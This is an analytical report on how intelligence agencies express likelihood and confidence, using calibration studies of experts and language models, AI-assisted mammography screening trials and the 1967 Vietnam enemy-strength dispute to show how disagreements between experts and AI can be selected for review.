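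### What confidence is supposed to cover

The directive lists what confidence may rest on, but does not define low, moderate or high. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than missing definitions, because one scale is carrying several different ideas. Guidelines from two US agencies, for instance, counted the number of sources towards confidence, although a single source can be enough to settle a question. They propose to separate three things:

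- **Reliability of the evidence**, meaning how far the judgment depends on facts about this case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion**, meaning how widely informed people could differ about the right probability.
- **Responsiveness to new information**, meaning how much the analyst expects the judgment to change with further work in the time available.

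All three can vary while the probability stays the same. A 50% forecast for an election may come from a rigorous study of an even race or from someone who has not looked at the race.

In 2007 US analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that he could offer the judgment only with low confidence, because the agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. If Hayden had given him only a percentage, Bush would have known how likely a weapons programme was, but not how much of that estimate rested on inference.

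The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the third idea deserves its own line. Estimates of the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Both would have answered yes on a yes-or-no form. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell said that the counterterrorism staff was coming off a run of successes, whereas he had worked on Iraq's supposed weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. In autumn 2010 Obama had asked for more collection. By the following spring the agencies had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and every week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants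 would leave. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading, this change in the prospect of learning more settled the decision, because the evidence was no more reliable and opinion no less divided than before.

One experiment tested whether officials use these distinctions by giving 223 students at the US National War College, most of them military officers, three invented decisions, including a hostage rescue. The text gave a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound, and described each of the three aspects of confidence as strong or weak. Each aspect had its own effect on how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could also tell the three aspects apart when making their own forecasts. Officials evidently use this information when it is spelled out, as it was in these scenarios, but the experiment is no evidence that they could infer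 it from the words "low confidence".

### The agencies on the origin of COVID-19

In August 2021, US intelligence agencies used both likelihood and confidence to report their disagreement over how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural exposure to an infected animal was most likely, with low confidence. One agency thought a laboratory-associated incident was most likely, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three more agencies could not settle on either explanation. Every agency considered both plausible.

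That is much more informative than a majority vote, because readers learn that the larger camp considered its own evidence weak and that three agencies preferred giving no answer to giving a weak one. The fuller version, ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, also lists what could settle the question, such as details of the earliest cases, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close relative before the outbreak.

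But the likelihoods are nearly useless for comparison. With two plausible explanations, "most likely" can mean anything from just over 50% upwards. Two agencies that put natural origin at 55% and 45% would report opposite conclusions despite being only ten points apart, while two that put it at 55% and 90% would report the same conclusion. Readers outside the agencies cannot tell how far apart the estimates are.

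The confidence levels do not show the reasons behind them. During the study, analysts reviewed the intelligence reports and found that most were consistent with both explanations and the rest lacked credibility, which is a clear reason for low confidence. ODNI adds that plausible arguments for the opposing explanation also tempered the agencies' confidence. But a plausible rival explanation is a reason to lower the likelihood, and an analyst who also lowers confidence because of it counts the same doubt twice. The report also breaks the directive's rule throughout by putting "assess with low confidence" and "most likely" in the same sentence.

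A later ODNI report (2023) named the Department of Energy and the FBI as the agencies that favoured a laboratory incident, and noted that their reasons differed. It gave neither the reasons nor the confidence levels. ProPublica pointed out that press reports supplied the levels, which were low for the Department of Energy and moderate for the FBI. When two agencies reach the same conclusion for different reasons, their findings may strongly support each other or may agree only by coincidence, and a reader needs the reasons to know which.

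The CIA was among the agencies that were undecided on the origin of COVID-19 until January 2025, when it announced that it considered a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, with low confidence. CBS News reported that the change was not based on new intelligence. The previous director, Bill Burns, had pushed the analysts to take a position, and according to a US official quoted by KRDO they had done so before the Trump administration took office. A fresh look at old reports may have shifted the analysts' odds by a few points, or their odds may have hardly moved and they became willing to name the side they leaned towards. Recording a numerical probability before and after the change would have shown which of these happened. According to Fortune (2025), low confidence suggests evidence that is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", and each of these problems needs a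 different remedy.

The confidence level was also the first detail that public accounts dropped. The Daily Mail ran a headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback rated a misrepresentation. The White House subtitled its *Lab Leak* (2025) "The True Origins of Covid-19". Neither scale can show whether anyone pressured the analysts. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, had influenced the assessments (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). Whatever the documents prove, a reader could not have confirmed or ruled out such influence from the words "low confidence".

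### Whether the numbers mean what they should

Suppose the expert and the AI both give percentages. The two are still comparable only if 70% from one is worth about as much as 70% from the other. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A perfectly calibrated source satisfies

$$P(\text{event happens} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

for every $p$ it uses, so that of all the events it calls 70% likely, 70% happen. One forecast cannot establish this. The 80% forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, described earlier, came true, and would have been just as compatible with a source whose 80% forecasts come true half the time. Calibration isn't the same as being informative, either. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to take an umbrella.

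Human experts can be badly overconfident when they judge probabilities. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. The officials assessed statements such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The error was larger for the statements they thought likely, so they were especially prone to believe things that were false. A random subset of answers used the directive's words instead of percentages, and the overconfidence was much the same.

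These were quick survey answers, given without colleagues or reviewers, so finished intelligence may be different. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. A brief warning can also reduce overconfidence. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence and looking at a graph of it made noticeably better judgments than those who did not.

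An official who says 90% may be less likely to be right than an AI system that says 72%. If the official is as overconfident as the average participant in the survey, the 90% should be read as 57%, while the AI's 72% needs no adjustment if the system is well calibrated. The organisation cannot know whether this is the case without a track record for both.

An institution that uses a language model's probability first has to know how it was obtained. A developer can read off the probability that the model assigns internally to "yes" and to "no" as the next word. A user can ask for a percentage, which the model generates like any other text. Or someone can ask the question fifty times and count the answers. The three results can differ, and good calibration in one doesn't guarantee it in the others. Training can also affect calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the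 model's internal probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right on a multiple-choice test before the final training that turned it into an assistant, but the match was considerably worse afterwards.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best-known test of 2025, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked leading models very difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models usually gave wrong answers with high confidence, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. This result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Any source will look overconfident on questions chosen because similar sources got them wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

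*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on one set of questions. Most tests that developers use to judge their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If this is correct, greater capability alone won't stop the guessing, but different scoring could.

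An organisation has to measure how well calibrated its own model is on the kind of question it asks, and measure again when the supplier changes the model. The same applies to the model's tendency to agree with its user.

### Why a model's certainty is not confidence

Machine-learning researchers, including Phan and colleagues, use "confidence" for the probability a model attaches to its answer. Under the directive, that number is a likelihood. If a screen shows "confidence: 72%", the 72% belongs in the likelihood column, and someone still has to assess the evidence to fill in the confidence column. Anyone who records the number as "fairly high confidence" tells readers that the evidence is good when nobody has looked at it.

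A model's prose can mislead in the same way. When a human analyst writes firmly about a cargo, colleagues may assume the analyst has solid evidence. A language model can write an equally firm paragraph from a detailed manifest, a single press report or only general patterns in its training data. If a user asks the model to rate its confidence, it will generate "moderate" or "high" as readily as it generated the answer, so that rating also needs a track record of accuracy before anyone relies on it.

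Someone therefore has to judge confidence, in the directive's sense, by examining which documents the model had, how old and reliable they were, what was missing, and how the model has done on similar questions. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by CETaS, a research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, gives this duty to the intelligence staff who produce the assessment, not the decision-maker who reads it. That seems right, since a minister with ten minutes for a briefing can't realistically ask about error rates.

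### An analyst's phrase and a model's percentage in the same form

Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway and remarks that its owners will probably extend it "sooner or later". Suppose an analyst today calls an extension "likely, low confidence", and a model gives it 72%. (Everything else in this example is invented.)

The first step is to check that the analyst and the model answered the same question. If the analyst means "sooner or later" and the model was answering about this year, they are not disagreeing. Both should have been given the same wording, such as "Will the runway be longer than 12,000 feet on 31 December?" The analyst then states the probability they meant by "likely", and a reviewer fills in the remaining details.

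| | Analyst | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 60% ("likely") | 72% ("likely") |
| Record on similar questions | Too few to count | 180 earlier answers between 65% and 80%, of which 104 came true (58%) |
| Evidence about this airfield | A satellite photograph of paving machines, and one untested informant | A written description of the same photograph |
| General assumptions | The air force wants to base heavy bombers there | Countries often extend runways of this kind |
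| Range of opinion | Three colleagues, asked separately: 45–75% | Ten new sessions with the question reworded: 61–79% |
| Confidence | Low | Low, assigned by the reviewer |
| If survey stakes appear beyond the runway's end | 85% | 88% |
| If the paving machines leave | 35% | 68% |
| Next chance to learn more | New photograph in ten days | The same photograph |

The analyst's 60% and the model's 72% both count as "likely" under the directive, although they are 12 points apart. The model's record narrows that gap. When the model has given answers near 72%, the event has happened 58% of the time, and with 180 cases chance could account for about seven points either way. Its 72% should therefore probably be read as something close to the analyst's 60%. If the analyst had meant 78% by "likely", the same correction would have widened the gap from 6 points to 20, and nobody could have seen this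 from the words.

The reviewer gets the last two likelihoods in the model's column by adding each imagined report to the documents in a new session. Asking the model what would change its answer is quicker, but its explanation may not match what it does. The analyst's estimate falls by 25 points if the machines leave and the model's by only four, so the model's 72% is based mostly on what countries generally do with runways and very little on evidence about this one.

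The spread across the ten sessions shows how much the model's answer depends on wording. But all ten draw on the same training and the same description of the photograph, so a narrow spread shows only that the model is consistent, and it could still be wrong. The colleagues' range of 45–75% is a better indication of how far informed people might differ, provided they did not confer.

If the analyst's view goes forward, the report can easily comply with the directive's ban on mixing the scales by stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences: "The runway will probably (60%) be longer than 12,000 feet on 31 December. Our confidence is low, because we have one photograph and an informant we have not tested." A busy editor will want to cut the second sentence.

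## Choosing which disagreements to review

In the runway example, the analyst's 60% and the model's 72% meant roughly the same thing once a reviewer had allowed for the model's record, so convening a panel over that gap would waste time. But if an organisation never reviews disagreements, some default decides which answer it uses. Depending on the default, it may rubber-stamp the AI's answers or override them by reflex. It therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for which disagreements to review.

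### What can trigger a review

In choosing which disagreements to review, whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold often matters more than how far apart they are. If a commander would intercept a ship at any probability above 50%, an analyst's 60% and a model's 95% lead to the same order, but estimates of 45% and 55% lead to opposite orders.

The two possible errors are rarely equally harmful. If missing a shipment of nuclear parts is much worse than inspecting a harmless shipment, a case may be worth reviewing when the model estimates a 15% chance that the shipment contains nuclear parts and the analyst has dismissed the possibility.

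Whether a judgment needs review also depends on whether the action it supports can be undone. Ordering another satellite photograph commits nobody to anything, but boarding a foreign ship in wartime can't be undone, so the judgment behind it needs a check even if nobody disagrees. A rule requiring review before such actions would have covered the false ship report, which nobody had disputed.

Finally, a case may be unlike those the AI was tested on. A good record on typed cargo manifests says little about handwritten ones.

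These considerations fit into one inequality. Suppose that without a review the organisation goes with its default answer. A review is worth holding when

$$qL - rM > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the review corrects a wrong default, and $L$ is the loss that error would have caused. The chance that the review overturns a right default is $r$, the resulting loss is $M$, and $c$ is the cost of the review itself. Intelligence services can seldom estimate these values. Breast screening comes closer to doing so than almost any other field, because its programs have a written procedure for disagreement and eventually learn who had cancer.

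### Double reading and arbitration

Screening services X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. Two readers, usually radiologists, assess each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German rule, under which one suspicious reading is enough to call a consensus conference. At the conference, the two readers and a head radiologist decide together. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that British services follow one of two main rules. Some send only disagreements to arbitration, and others send every case in which at least one reader wants to recall the woman.

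No panel looks at a scan that both readers call normal. Only about 6 in 1,000 women in the German study turned out to have cancer, so a panel for every scan would spend nearly all its time on healthy women. A recall is only a decision to look further, so a mistaken recall is easier to correct than a mistaken all-clear.

The two readings are less independent than the name "double reading" suggests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five NHS services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

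### AI in place of the second reader

Warren and colleagues replayed the screening of 50,000 women at two London centres, with Google's mammography AI in place of the second reader. Pairs drawn from a group of 22 readers arbitrated the disputed scans under each centre's usual rule. The women had been screened years earlier, so the researchers knew who had developed cancer in the next 39 months.

Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Part of the rise may be because the AI cannot defer to a colleague's decision. Kelly and colleagues calculated that the replacement would still reduce total reader time across their five services by 32%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

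Accuracy after arbitration was about the same with or without the AI. One reader plus the AI found 49.2% of all cancers detected within the 39 months, and two human readers found 48.0%. Both percentages are low because the total includes cancers that went undetected for up to three years. One reader plus the AI correctly cleared 96.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.5% for two human readers.

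### Sorting scans by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI score to decide, before anyone had disagreed, how many radiologists would read each scan. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the double-reading group, and did 44% less reading, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of them might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography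 screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set for calling AI no worse, but the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

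This is the strongest evidence that selective review can match reviewing everything, but it cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the AI's help during reading.

Another option is to sort cases by the AI's uncertainty. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which the AI decided alone when its prediction was certain enough, and radiologists read the other 61.9% of scans. Recalls and detected cancers barely changed. But one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found would not have been recalled, because the AI gave her a low score and classed it as certain.

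England began a larger comparison in November 2026. The EDITH trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three groups: one in which AI replaces the second reader, one in which AI sorts the scans, and one in which two people read the scans, as they do now. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports from the University of Cambridge's announcement that at least one radiologist will still read every scan, and that the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice.

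### An alert after the radiologist has called a scan normal

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested the expert-first order with 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it showed nothing until the radiologist had called the scan normal. It then displayed an alert marking the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

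At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The AI rated 3,959 of their scans (1.5%) suspicious enough for an alert, but radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts (48%). Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 were eventually recalled and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed those cancers, but this may be slightly overstated, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same scans unaided.

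PRAIM also counted the opposite disagreements, in which a scan went to a consensus conference even though the AI had tagged it as normal.

| | Radiologist said normal, AI raised an alert | AI said normal, scan went to conference |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 1,000 disagreements | 91 | 2.5 |
| Recalls without cancer for each cancer found | 1.7 | 94 |

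The last row shows what the inequality above means in practice. If we ignore the reviewers' time, acting on the alerts is worthwhile if missing a cancer is worse than about two unnecessary recalls. Holding a conference over a scan that the AI classifies as normal is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is worse than 94 unnecessary recalls. Many people would still want both reviews, but a service short of radiologists can see which to cut back first, provided it counts the two kinds of disagreement separately.

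Overall, radiologists in the PRAIM study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates were about equal. These figures needed heavy statistical correction because the study was not randomised and radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their old program for the harder ones, partly because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together.

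### What panels do with cases only the AI flagged

A rule for sending cases to a panel is useful only if the panel takes those cases seriously. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and if either radiologist or the AI flagged a scan, it went to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the outcome for 54,991 women, of whom 5,480 went to discussion. The last column below is the product of the article's two percentages.

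| Who flagged the scan | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged the scan as when only one radiologist had, yet the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were over six times as likely to have cancer. The panels may have been prejudiced against the AI, but the 22% cancer rate among these women covers only the cases the panels found convincing. The cases they dismissed could have been much weaker, and the researchers note that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Only follow-up of the dismissed cases can show whether the panels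 were prejudiced.

The London study by Warren and colleagues had that follow-up, though for a different AI and different panels. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 2,307 scans of women without cancer and 93 of women who had cancer or developed it, so 96% of these dismissals were right. But they also removed most of the AI's advantage in flagging interval cancers. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of these cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these shares fell to 9% and 6%.

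The AI was right about some of the 93 only by luck. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. If a panel dismissed one of these scans because it found nothing at the marked spot, its reasoning was sound even though it missed a cancer.

Gathering new evidence can be more useful than prolonging a discussion. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom the AI rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure". With this approach, a disagreement leads directly to another test, without anyone first having to decide whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the mammogram.

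### Cases unlike those the AI was tested on

Google's AI could not process 8.7% of the London scans, for example because the woman had implants or the set did not contain exactly four images. Those scans would still need two human readers. Unfamiliar cases like these are easier to identify because the software cannot process them.

Images unlike those the AI was trained on are harder to catch when the AI still processes them and gives them an ordinary-looking score. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's AI, although they make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. On Siemens images, the share of cancers found by one reader plus the AI was 5.7 percentage points lower than the share found by two readers, but there were only 35 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI recommended recalling 10.9% of women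 scanned with one newer model and 6.3% of those scanned with the manufacturer's previous model.

Unfamiliar cases can also mislead the expert and the AI together. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looked at patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Eighteen had cancers that were found after a normal screening result, and the AI had given only one of the eighteen an elevated score. Unfamiliar cases should therefore trigger a review whether or not anyone disagrees. Someone has to list in advance what counts as unfamiliar, such as a new sensor, a language the model was not tested on or a type of document it has not handled before.

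### Sampling cases where expert and AI agree

The percentages that Warren and colleagues report imply that the first reader and the AI both passed about 39,800 scans. About 250 of these, or one in 160, came from women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months, and no rule based on disagreement would have sent those scans to a panel.

Not all of the 250 were mistakes, since some tumours would not have been visible yet. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers classed 8 of 46 interval cancers as clear misses and another 10 as showing slight but significant signs. These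 reviewers knew that a cancer had followed, which makes faint signs easier to see. A fairer audit would mix such scans with normal ones and not tell the reviewers which are which.

Audits like these start from known cancers and work backwards. Where errors are more common, reviewing a random sample of agreed cases also works, and it can show whether a low rate of disagreement reflects accuracy or shared errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a random sample of 100 agreed cases would contain about 2 errors if the expert and the AI err independently, and about 8 if they share 75 errors. Reviewing the sample would directly correct very few errors, but finding about 8 would suggest to the organisation that the expert and the AI are no longer judging independently.

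The auditor has to be someone who has seen neither the expert's answer nor the AI's. It makes sense to sample more heavily where an error would have serious consequences.

### Choosing reviews when outcomes arrive late or never

When women are recalled after screening, further tests usually show within weeks whether they have cancer, and most cancers that screening missed surface within a few years. In intelligence, the decision often determines whether the agency learns if its assessment was right. If a navy boards a ship, it learns what was in the hold, but if it lets the ship pass, it may never know. An agency that measured its triggers only on cases it acted on would learn about its false alarms but almost nothing about its misses.

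The German numbers therefore don't carry over, and neither does any particular threshold, but the practice of recording the direction of each disagreement does. An agency can count the cases that only the model flagged separately from those that only the analyst flagged, and see which kind of review more often turns up a document or fact that changes the answer. This is a weaker measure than whether the final answer was right, because a new fact can also mislead.

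An office can use two of the triggers without waiting for outcomes. It can require a review whenever a disagreement concerns an action it could not reverse or a kind of material its model was never tested on. It can then use its remaining capacity for disagreements in which the expert's and the model's assessments would lead to different decisions, starting with those that have the worst possible consequences. It should also review a few randomly chosen disagreements that the rule would have skipped, to find out what the rule leaves out. Old questions with known answers provide another check, although the answers may have been in the model's training data.

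New evidence could also help settle many intelligence disagreements, as with the extra MRI scan. If the analyst and the model disagree about a runway and a new photograph is due in ten days, waiting for it may be better than convening a panel, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

### Signs that the selection has gone wrong

Alert fatigue sets in when so many warnings are false that people stop examining them. Older mammography software created this risk. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* found that an older program put false marks on 83% of 242 scans without cancer, and an AI-based one on 52%. PRAIM's alert was due on only 1.5% of scans. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on those, compared with 30 on scans with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag, so they were evidently still examining them. If both the time spent and the share of accepted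 alerts fall while the alerts are as accurate as before, people have probably stopped examining the alerts. Slipping a few old cases with known answers in among the new ones would confirm this.

Thresholds are harder to oversee because there are often good reasons to change them. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI silently alongside live screening at two services. With a threshold based on scans from 2016, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. They raised the threshold after about two weeks, mainly because of those rates. Staff can see within days how much work such a change saves, but the cancers missed because of it take years to appear.

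Pressure to save labour will be strong. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, and EDITH will not remove the immediate need for more, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Reading would fall by 57%, and the detection rate would be 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, instead of 17.6% higher. On those figures the trade looks very favourable, but the radiologists who read those scans found 20 cancers among them, and only they were in a position to notice if the tag became less reliable.

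A supplier can change the threshold without anyone at the organisation deciding to. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. If a service sends only top-scoring cases to two readers, that update changes who gets a second reader. This update was probably an improvement, although the share of interval cancers with a top score stayed at about 45%. An organisation should log every change of threshold or version with the reason for it, and test the change on old cases with known outcomes before it takes effect.

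A panel that routinely dismisses one side will have a lopsided rate of overruling, but a lopsided rate can also be correct, as ScreenTrustCAD illustrates. One test for bias is to hide the source of each judgment in a random share of cases. If the panel dismisses the AI much less often in those cases, the label is influencing its decisions. Not all of that influence is prejudice. The London arbitrators knew that Google's AI did not look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which is a legitimate reason to discount the AI's judgment when those images show that a suspicious spot has not changed in years.

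## Finding out what the disagreement rests on

A reviewer can usually save time by asking why the two sides differ before asking which is right. Arguing about a ship's cargo won't help if one side has read a report the other has never seen, or if the two mean different things by "nuclear parts". The reviewer can look for five causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
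| Different evidence | Only the analyst has read an informant's report | Give each side what it lacked and ask again |
| Different trust in a source | Both have the report, but only the model relies on it | Check the informant's record, or find a source that doesn't depend on the informant |
| Different assumptions | The analyst takes for granted that nobody would ship nuclear parts openly | Write the assumptions down and test those that the answer depends on |
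| Different definitions | One side counts any part a nuclear plant could use, the other only parts made for one | Agree on a definition, or answer under both |
| Different views of which error is worse | Both see a 30% chance, but only one would raise the alarm | Record the shared probability and leave the choice to whoever decides on action |

A disagreement often has several causes at once. In 1967, two parts of the US government argued over a number for most of a year, then settled on a figure without separating the several causes of their disagreement.

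### Whom to count in Vietnam

The CIA and MACV, the US military command in Vietnam, disagreed about the size of the communist forces in South Vietnam. In May 1967 MACV's total was 292,000, while the CIA told the State Department that the number was probably around 500,000. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who had worked hardest on the question, had put it at 600,000 the previous December. Ford's account in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* draws largely on the agency's files. He had drafted estimates on Vietnam and is not a neutral judge, but some of his strongest evidence comes from military officers.

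That November the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, which an archive lists under a misleading title, the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). Four days earlier, Adams had commented on the draft paragraph by paragraph in a memo, the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967). The table compares his figures with the agreed ones. A reviewer later did the sorting in the last column, which nobody had done at the time.

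| Group | Agreed estimate | Adams | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 | More, because the count omitted many small local units | Evidence |
| Support troops | 35,000–40,000 | Perhaps double | Assumptions used to fill gaps in the records |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | Upper end at least 120,000 | Trust in captured documents |
| Political organisers | 75,000–85,000, outside the military total | At least 100,000 | Definition |
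| Self-defence forces, open and secret | No figure | 120,000, from a MACV draft | Definition |

The self-defence forces made the largest difference. According to the CIA estimate, the open ones included people of all ages, many of them women. They were mostly unarmed and served part-time in their own villages, building bunkers and warning of approaching troops. MACV's negotiators argued that such people had no military significance. This is reasonable for a general expecting to fight regular troops, but less so for an officer sending a patrol into a village, because these villagers inflicted casualties, as the drafters acknowledged.

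Either definition would have worked if used consistently. But the drafters left these groups out of the military total while noting that the CIA estimate's "military losses" included some of their members. Subtracting dead villagers from a total that never included them makes the force appear to shrink faster than it is.

The agreed military total was 223,000–248,000. With the estimate's own figure for political organisers and MACV's draft figure for the self-defence forces, it rises to 418,000–453,000. Adams thought the total was "something over half a million", so most of the gap came from disagreement about whom to count. The agencies could have dealt with that part without new intelligence by printing both totals and labelling them. Creighton Abrams, MACV's deputy commander, had seen in August that including the self-defence forces would bring the total to 420,000–431,000, compared with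 the 299,000 that MACV had given the press. He wanted to omit them because he expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion".

The two sides had read the same captured documents on the number of guerrillas but trusted them differently. Some of the documents gave a figure of 170,000–180,000 for early 1966, which the drafters considered almost certainly exaggerated. Adams had found Viet Cong personnel records essentially honest, though he allowed that some officials might inflate their numbers to look important and others might understate them to avoid handing over men. He also compared the agreed figure of 70,000–90,000 with other data. A fall to that level from 170,000 would be a loss of 47–59%, while the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by only 31%, according to South Vietnamese figures. This doesn't prove him right, because guerrillas die in battle more often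 than farmers do, but a disagreement about a source calls for this kind of outside check.

Part of the disagreement came from people defending a figure they didn't believe. Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's count, privately told a CIA analyst that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay within 300,000 because that was the command's position. Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in the negotiations, admitted years later that he had not believed it. A reviewer can sort a disagreement by cause only if both sides report what they think, and a representative ordered to defend a position can't do that.

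In September George Carver of the CIA took a team to Saigon to reach a common figure. After three days of angry exchanges he accepted most of MACV's position, including its refusal to put a number on the self-defence forces. Participants disagree about whether the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered him to give in. Helms said he did not remember giving such an order, but that he had wanted agreed figures and it "didn't mean a damn" which ones.

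Readers of the estimate could hardly have guessed any of this. The conclusions at the front gave 118,000 regulars and 70,000–90,000 guerrillas. The drafters added only deep in the text that the whole organisation was "considerably greater" than the military total, and that CIA and military analysts had previously underestimated every group except the regulars. Anyone who remembered the previous year's total of 285,000–305,000 would have thought the enemy was now much smaller, although the two totals covered different groups.

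The drafts show how the uncertainty disappeared. Adams records that the first draft gave 75,000–100,000 support troops. Later drafts gave 50,000–75,000, then 40,000–60,000, then "at least 35–40,000" with a remark, later deleted, that the number could be considerably higher.

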